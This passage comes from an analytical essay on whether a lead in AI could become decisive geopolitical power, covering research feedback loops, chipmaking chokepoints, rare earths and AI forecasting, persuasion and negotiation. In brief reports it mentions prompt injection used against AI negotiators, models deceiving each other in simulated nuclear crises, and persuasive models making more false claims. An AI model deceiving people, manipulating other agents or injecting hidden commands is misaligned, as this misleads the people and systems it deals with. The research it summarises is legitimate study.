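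The second step of the argument therefore holds only if returns are well above 1. At 1.07, the leader pulls away so slowly that one leaked discovery could undo the gain. At 1.89, the six-month lead becomes a fifteenfold advantage within a year of the leader's start, and the follower would find it very hard to catch up without stealing the leader's work. All the growth in the example comes from software, so it must stop once the software is as efficient as the hardware allows. A follower who keeps going would then catch up.

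The estimate of 1.07 is Tadepalli's own, from October 2026. The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold, and the returns are the ratio of the logarithms of these two growth factors. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and lets AI do only the shorter ones. Earlier models treated research labour as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI becomes more efficient at the tasks it can do and also takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

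The second condition looks easier to meet. Tadepalli estimates from METR's data on time horizons that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. At the current pace, a follower six months behind would have about 4.5 times as much human work left as the leader. The estimated returns for this condition are 3.45, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

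In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from such ranges, both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the choice of ranges. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress never accelerated by itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but it did so 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so 49% is too high if that is a serious limit.

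Davidson took METR's findings at Anthropic as moderate evidence that the feedback loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but still thinks either outcome is possible. Even without such acceleration, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. A leader that automated first would then gain from a head start, though the follower would get the same speedup once it automated too.

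### From better models to other kinds of power

The third step of the argument is easiest to accept in domains that consist of thinking and leave much room for improvement. An AI company with a better model should soon be better at hacking, as the jump that came with Mythos Preview showed. A better model adds nothing in correspondence chess, which has no room left for improvement, and technology research needs laboratories as well as ideas.

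*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a way to estimate the last of these effects. It models research effort as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The exponent of 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on staff. If AI multiplied cognitive labour a hundredfold while physical labour and equipment stayed the same, research effort would rise about 25-fold. The paper predicts that the resulting inventions would make industry expand rapidly, which would supply more laboratories and machines.

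In this model, a rival with a third of the leader's cognitive labour would need 13 times as many laboratories and machines to do as much research. But the formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so additional cognitive labour can raise research output without limit, even if the number of laboratories and machines stays fixed. Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.5, with the same weights, and that the leader has multiplied its cognitive labour by 300 and the rival by 100. The rival then needs only about 2% more laboratories and machines to draw level, because both sides have more ideas than they can test.

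The fourth step then depends on how quickly the leader can build. A model can write the plans for a weapon or a factory in an afternoon, but people and machines still have to build the thing itself, and the follower is only months behind. The leader could gain time by using its model where no construction is needed, above all in hacking, or by stopping the follower from getting the computers it needs to catch up.

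## Advanced chipmaking and the power to withhold

Since 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from getting the computers that advanced AI needs. American companies design most of the chips, but factories in Taiwan make the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. These machines are a chokepoint, meaning a supply that one party controls and others cannot soon replace.

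### Why the best chips need extreme ultraviolet light

A chipmaker prints circuits by photolithography. A machine projects light from a patterned plate, the mask, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals remove part of the coating, and etching copies the pattern into the layer below. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Smaller transistors use less energy per calculation and more of them fit on a chip, so chipmakers want to print the finest lines they can.

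Light blurs very fine detail. For evenly spaced lines, the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is

*w* = *k* × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor *k* depends on the mask and the chemistry, and for this kind of pattern it can't go below 0.25. That sets a hard limit for each type of machine:

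| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Narrowest line in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Newest EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Immersion machines put a layer of water above the wafer to focus the light more tightly. They can still make chips with finer lines than 36 nanometres (nm) through multipatterning, in which the factory splits a dense pattern into several sparse ones and prints them in turn. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began producing its "7 nm" generation in 2018. (The name is a label, since the finest lines on such a chip are about 20 nm wide.)

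Every extra exposure takes machine time and gives the factory another chance to misplace a line. Suppose that ten layers of a chip each need either one EUV exposure or four DUV exposures, and that each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. Then 90% of the chips survive with EUV and 67% with DUV, which also takes four times as many exposures. The disadvantage grows as the lines get finer. TSMC is now making 2 nm chips, but *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) concludes that a chipmaker without EUV can't effectively go below 7 nm.

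### Why nobody has copied ASML

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by turning about 50,000 droplets of molten tin into plasma every second. The best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so after ten reflections about 3% is left. The source therefore has to be very bright, and the mirrors have to be almost perfectly smooth.

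None of this is secret. American national laboratories did much of the early research, and a group of companies led by Intel paid for more in the 1990s. Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, gave up on EUV, but ASML continued with money from Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It shipped its first test machines in 2006, and commercial production with EUV began only in 2019.

A rival that has read all the papers still lacks ASML's suppliers. The company buys from 5,100 of them, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Only the German company Zeiss can currently make the mirrors, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. A competitor therefore has to match ASML, Zeiss and some of Zeiss's own suppliers.

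Much of the skill is also tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and can't fully write it down, so it can move with them when they change jobs. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that former ASML engineers, working under false names, finished an EUV prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, using parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produces EUV light, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) found that it had still made no chips as of August 2026, so even people who had worked on the original could not quickly reproduce it.

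Making the machine reliable takes even longer. If each of its 100,000 parts has one chance in 100,000 of failing on a given day, and any failure stops the machine, it will run without stopping on only 37% of days. The chipmaker then has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, by running wafers, finding the faults and trying again. ASML and its customers spent thirteen years on these problems between the first test machines and commercial production.

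### China's machines and target dates

If the Shenzhen prototype is about where ASML was in 2006, adding thirteen years to 2025 gives 2038. Low and colleagues also take the late 2030s as the starting point for forecasts of commercial-scale Chinese EUV production. The Chinese government is aiming for working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. These dates don't conflict, because a laboratory can make a few working chips many years before a factory can make millions at an acceptable cost.

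China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach works, it can take apart old machines, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers on the project, as StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* describes. But ASML could buy the best parts in the world and test its machines with the best chipmakers. Chinese engineers can do neither, and they have had the most trouble with the optics.

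In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it says has 90% Chinese parts and will be ready for commercial use in three to five years. Its power is 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more, so with the same optics each exposure would take at least 17 times as long. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. That is a good reason to discount public prototypes, but the secret Shenzhen project may be further along than any of them.

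China has made more progress with the older DUV technology. In July 2026 Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology began mass-producing immersion machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the company has delivered five, which chipmakers are now testing.

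Only a month earlier, Low and colleagues had given the mid-2030s as their baseline for large-scale commercial production at 7 nm with Chinese immersion DUV machines. Five machines on trial are a long way from that, so the news doesn't yet contradict their forecast, though ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents it as an embarrassment for them. James compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. But if China doubled its output every year, it would reach 130 in 2031, so China could still beat the forecast.

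The number of machines is also a poor guide to who made the difficult parts. Drawing on Financial Times reporting, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that China's flagship DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If Zeiss and the German government can stop those lenses from reaching China, China will have to make its own before it can expand production.

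### What the lead has bought

The US government began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block EUV sales to China, and no EUV machine has entered China. The United States has some legal power over ASML because the machines' light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and American export law can cover foreign products that contain American technology. In October 2022 the Biden administration added broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands later restricted the more advanced DUV machines as well, but China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024.

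The effect is easiest to see in data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite images to count and measure its cooling equipment, which indicates how much electricity the computers can use. They also worked out which Huawei chips were available when each building opened. They estimate that the site's working chips have the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip commonly used for comparison. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

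Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They found two other Chinese sites that may be slightly larger than Horinger, but none close to Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not what limits Horinger. Huawei's Ascend 910C chip has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times, so Huawei needs more than three chips to match one B200 or B300. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still only an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

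Estimates of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei vary much more. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 25 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicts that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's, which implies a gap of more than 200 times. Both estimates put Huawei far behind, but they cover different periods and may count different things, so neither is a safe basis for a precise figure.

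Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory as well as lithography. AI chips need this memory, made of stacked memory chips, to receive data quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same two years, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. As the memory shortage eased, Huawei would then be held back by its limited access to advanced manufacturing.

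### What it has not bought

American companies have not turned this into a comparable lead in AI models. If the computing power of the largest data centres doubled every year, a fourteenfold gap would equal a lead of almost four years. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from weeks to nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the upper figure.

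One reason is that Chinese developers have supplemented Chinese chips with smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and answers from American models. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes moves by Washington and American AI companies in November 2026 to block all three. If the gap between American and Chinese models now widens, chips mattered more than the close race suggested. If it stays the same, Chinese developers have probably learned to make similar progress with fewer resources.

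They are also moving their work to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Answering users' questions is easier for Huawei's chips than training a model, because a company can divide the questions among separate groups of chips, whereas the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

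Export controls may have hastened this change by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. The leader can also weaken its own advantage by selling chips, because control over chipmaking machines is worth much less to a government that allows exports of the chips they make. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal 37 sites like Horinger.

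### Rare earths and magnets

China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Several go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles, and adding dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets working at high temperatures. The ores occur in many countries, but separating the metals is difficult and dirty, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

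In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short of these materials within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. The US government responded by restricting sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts to China, then lifted those restrictions that summer after China agreed to speed up licences. In July, the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years.

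The second round began at the end of that September, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. In October China added five more rare earths to its own export control list and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese material, much as the United States does with chips. It planned case-by-case reviews of any sale for making the most advanced chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. At the end of the month he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both governments suspended their newest measures for a year.

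That suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026. The day before, China extended it by two months, to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, but its ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licences are still in force. Each government has kept its older controls and temporarily suspended its newer ones.

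### Two vetoes

A veto lets one side stop something the other wants to do, but it does not give control over what the other does instead. Suppose the United States and China each produce 100 units when they trade, and each loses 20 if the other withholds its key supply. If the United States withholds chips and machines, China falls to 80 and can reply by withholding magnets, which takes the United States to 80 as well and leaves both poorer with neither ahead. Each would do better to keep supplying the other in return for the same treatment, which is roughly what the two governments agreed to in South Korea.

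If the losses were unequal, with China losing 40 units and the United States only 10, the United States might accept the exchange. But losing 30 units more than a rival does not mean submitting to it, and the weaker side could retaliate in other ways, including militarily.

The two chokepoints also take effect at different speeds. A car factory that can't buy magnets stops within weeks or months, when its stock runs out. A chipmaker that can't buy EUV machines keeps making the same chips and falls further behind each year. China's veto is therefore better for forcing a quick concession, and the American one for holding a rival back over a decade.

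How long each veto lasts may decide who gains. After China cut rare-earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan helped pay for an Australian supplier. A decade later, it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. If the United States and its allies could replace Chinese refining in eight years and China needed twelve to make EUV machines, the United States would have four years in which only its own veto worked. China would therefore have a strong reason to use its veto, or trade it for concessions, before the eight years were up. Either estimate could easily be wrong by more than four years, so neither government can count on such a period.

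The American veto is also harder to use, because it depends on other countries. China's commerce ministry can withhold magnets with one announcement, but Washington needs the Dutch government's cooperation to withhold lithography machines. The Dutch manufacturer ASML earned about 16% of its sales from China in the first half of 2026. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would close China's remaining legal route for importing immersion machines. Allies that have to bear the cost of each new restriction may eventually refuse to cooperate.

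### Faster design, slow manufacture

AI could upset this balance if it helped China make its own machines sooner. So far, the evidence that AI speeds up chip work comes mainly from design. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in its own Jalapeño chip and in chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. Leiphone's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* reports that the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14% on AMD's flagship graphics processor, which engineers had already refined for years. OpenAI and AMD did about a year's engineering in under five months, at least 2.4 times the usual pace.

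The models edited the code that describes what a circuit does in each clock cycle. They reorganised calculations, let operations share hardware and moved the points at which the circuit stores intermediate results. Software from the design company Synopsys then checked that each new version behaved like the old one and estimated its speed, power and size. On Jalapeño, the models made one multiplier about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI has confirmed this in finished chips.

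AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacture. Leiphone cautions that the 14% doesn't mean the whole processor will be 14% faster, and that AMD has no measurements from mass-produced chips yet. A circuit that looks smaller in code can need longer wires once engineers lay it out, which may cancel the gain. Even so, OpenAI (2026) took Jalapeño from design to production in nine months with help from its models, which suggests that at least some of the time saved in design isn't lost before production.

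Chip design suits AI because it is done largely in software. A model can write a thousand versions of a circuit and have a computer reject the bad ones the same day. But a wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, and engineers often can't choose the next change until they see the result of the last one. If raising the yield of a new process takes 20 such rounds, it takes five years, however fast the engineers think. AI can't get wafers through the factory much faster, but it can help by choosing better experiments, so that ten rounds are enough, or by finding faults in measurements that people would miss.

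Better design could still help China get more from the machines it has. Huawei plans to stack circuits to fit more of them on the same area of silicon, a method it calls LogicFolding, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first Ascend chip that uses it until 2030. If every redesign made a chip 14% faster, which is more than the AMD result supports, Huawei would need nine redesigns in a row to close the current gap between its 910C and Nvidia's B200. Nvidia's engineers have access to AI that is at least as good, so Nvidia can keep improving its chips too.

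If China took thirteen years to commercialize EUV machines, as ASML did, it would have them in 2038. If AI halved that time, China would have them in about 2031, which would weaken the American veto within a few years. But by then chipmakers with access to ASML would have years of experience with its newest EUV machines, so China could make its own advanced chips and still be a generation behind.

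## Forecasting, persuasion and strategy, where the ceiling is disputed

A government that controls a chokepoint still has to decide when to use it and guess how rivals and allies will respond. If better AI led to much better decisions like these, the country with the best models could get more out of every other advantage it had. Bostrom listed strategizing among the abilities for gaining power. But nobody knows how far today's best forecasters, negotiators and generals are from the best possible performance.

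### The case for a low ceiling

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little advantage, if any. The further ahead a plan reaches, they argue, the more it depends on accidents and on human choices that are hard to predict. At some point even the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb, so greater intelligence no longer helps a planner see further. They expect superior intelligence to matter much more in designing a bridge, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

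They support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick reasoning were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers.

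The same data contain some evidence against them. Executives' average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean among the smallest firms to 0.85 among the largest. The scores also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what a much more capable system would achieve.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for human weaknesses such as impatience, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

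Critics have answered both essays. One reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI system needs only one long-range plan that works. That point is a good one for a surprise attack but weaker for a rivalry in which the other side has years to respond. Another reader pointed out that scientists make long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and it was not obvious that his plan would succeed until Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

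*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that people can't tell from their own failures how much of the world is random. Human methods for predicting the shapes of proteins levelled off at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, which shows that a plateau in human performance need not be a real limit. The example may not carry over to elections, because a protein's chemistry largely determines its shape, while an election can depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

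These arguments mostly compare AI with people. When both rivals have good AI, what matters is how much the better model adds.

### A ceiling set by chance

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

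*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second comes from the forecaster's error. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the best expected score is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and one who says 50% has 0.25.

A gap this small is hard to detect. It would take about 340 questions on independent events like this one for the gap between the 70% and 60% forecasters to be twice its standard error.

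A small forecasting edge can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A buyer who knows that the true chance is 70% makes an average profit of 10 cents, but has a 30% chance of losing the whole stake. Over 100 independent bets of one contract each, the expected profit is $10 and the chance of an overall loss is only about 1%. A bettor who instead staked a quarter of their money each time would typically end up with almost nine times what they started with.

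An insurer or a trading firm makes enough separate decisions to profit from an edge in forecasting, but a government deciding once whether to blockade a neighbour does not. Knowing that the chance of success is 70% rather than 60% may not change its decision, and if it goes ahead, it may still fail.

### AI against expert forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus sets teams of AI systems, or bots, against professional forecasters. Its score for an event that happens is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability divided by the professionals'. On that scale, the 60% forecaster in the example would lose to a perfect one by an average of 2.2 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' results since 2024:

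| Season | Bot team's points per question against professionals | Did the professionals clearly win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals were still slightly ahead in the summer, but their lead was well within what luck could explain. Individual bots had also improved. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

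*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. But 99 questions are too few to establish which side forecasts better. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots' true deficit could have been twice that of the 60% forecaster, or they could have been ahead.

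Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has not clearly beaten a team of trained people. But the bots were 20 points behind as recently as mid-2025, and the results don't show that they will stop at parity. The gain between spring and summer was too small to show whether progress is continuing or has levelled off.

A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and gives similar results. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated that the best AI system's error on prediction-market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. Around the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, predicted in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would reach parity in November. In July, the institute reported in *AI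 models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The test shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a system can score well by staying close to that price.

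Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much the price helps. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 for copying it.

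The best AI and the best people may both be a little better than the market, while most AI systems add nothing to it. The market may therefore be close to the limit set by chance, though it probably left some room for improvement. On the 57 market questions whose outcomes are known, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100. Nobody can say how far below 0.083 a forecaster could get, because nobody observes the true probability of a one-off event.

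Some papers claim that AI already beats superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that these papers rely on questions with known answers. A model might have learned the answers in training or found them in a search. The live contests avoid this problem, but they provide little evidence about Barak and Edelman's argument because their questions usually resolve within months.

Even if AI's accuracy stops at the human level, it can produce far more forecasts than people can. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, whose system read election results in Amharic to answer one question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes another company's forecast, which took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, a ministry could ask 10,000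 questions for $80,000, whereas a team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars to answer one.

The same article shows how such an advantage can run out. The founder of a forecasting company told its author, Scott Alexander, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and others with similar systems had begun competing for the rest. A forecaster can profit only while market prices are wrong, and each successful bet helps to correct them.

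Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but says he has found no decisive refutation of their prediction. He expects to know within two years whether AI plateaus at the level of the best humans or far surpasses them.

### Weather

Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts that they can check within days, and physicists understand the weather well enough to estimate the limits of predicting it. Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument with weather, where complex models lose their advantage over simple ones at longer forecast ranges.

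Yet AI has recently improved these forecasts a great deal. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which the company described in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry reports that through September 6 of the 2026 season the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead. It only matched the official forecasts of storms' strength.

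Hurricane forecasters had decades of experience and some of the world's largest computers, and there was still a day to gain.

It is uncertain how much further ahead weather forecasts could reach. If errors doubled at a fixed rate, better measurements would always extend the forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that each improvement would help less than the one before, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. For example, if the first tenfold improvement in measurement added five days and each further one added half as much as the last, endless improvement would add only ten days in total.

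In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used detailed simulations to estimate that the limit for useful forecasts is about two weeks, and that cutting today's errors in starting conditions tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged this limit in 2025 with GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind. When they used hindsight to find the starting conditions that gave the best forecasts, GraphCast stayed useful for more than 30 days, but real forecasters don't have that hindsight. GraphCast's simulated atmosphere may also be easier to predict than the real one, since Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that another AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors.

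Unlike a hurricane, a rival government might change course when it learns of a forecast, so a good forecast of its plans can become wrong.

### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much in persuasion, which they compare to talking a child out of a toy. The largest experiments suggest that AI can be persuasive, but that making a model bigger makes it only slightly more persuasive.

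Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 language models write messages on American political issues and showed them to nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and staying on the subject, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

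Skill matters more in conversations. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), many of the same researchers had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts, made more difference. With such training, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. The most persuasive versions also tended to make more false claims.

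At that rate, a rival that trained its model with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would lose less than two points of persuasion and could probably make up the difference with better training. A gap that size could still decide a close election. But the participants were paid to take part, and real voters can end the conversation or talk to the other side's chatbot.

Most of these studies measured opinions, which people can change without losing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interest, and they had already criticised tests in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human opponents in most debates when it had personal information about the people it was trying to convince, but that experiment didn't test actions against self-interest either.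 It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These are evidence that a chatbot can do serious harm, but they don't show whether it persuades better than a person would.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. More than 1,200 people took a quiz that paid for correct answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Claude was better at both, and people who followed its bad advice lost money. This is only moderate evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the sums were small, the quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their interest, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than trained negotiators or fraudsters.

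### Diplomacy, negotiation and war games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. Meta's AI system Cicero combined a language model with a program that predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's. In 2022 it played 40 games against 82 people in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

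Cicero's league result was striking at the time, but it came mainly from good moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) studied about two dozen further games between Cicero and people, and found that Cicero was the stronger player but was worse than people at deceiving and persuading. The league games also allowed only a few minutes for each round of negotiation, and short time limits favour computers, as they do in chess.

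Newer language models can negotiate without a separate planning program. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding commands in a message to manipulate the other side's AI, which goes beyond bargaining well within the rules. Because entrants competed by writing instructions, the competition provides little evidence of how much a stronger model would gain.

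In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. The models could have given way, but none did, even under severe pressure. That might be shrewd bargaining or a serious failure of judgement, and the simulation doesn't show which, because no human leaders played the same crises and the decisions had no real consequences.

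### When a deeper plan helps

In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) explain why a small lead in planning might matter a great deal. Some moves are traps, attractive at first but bad several steps later. If a trap closes after eight steps, a planner who can look seven steps ahead walks into it, while one who can look eight ahead doesn't. The benefit of planning further ahead then rises in jumps, and the side that sees further can set traps that the other can't avoid.

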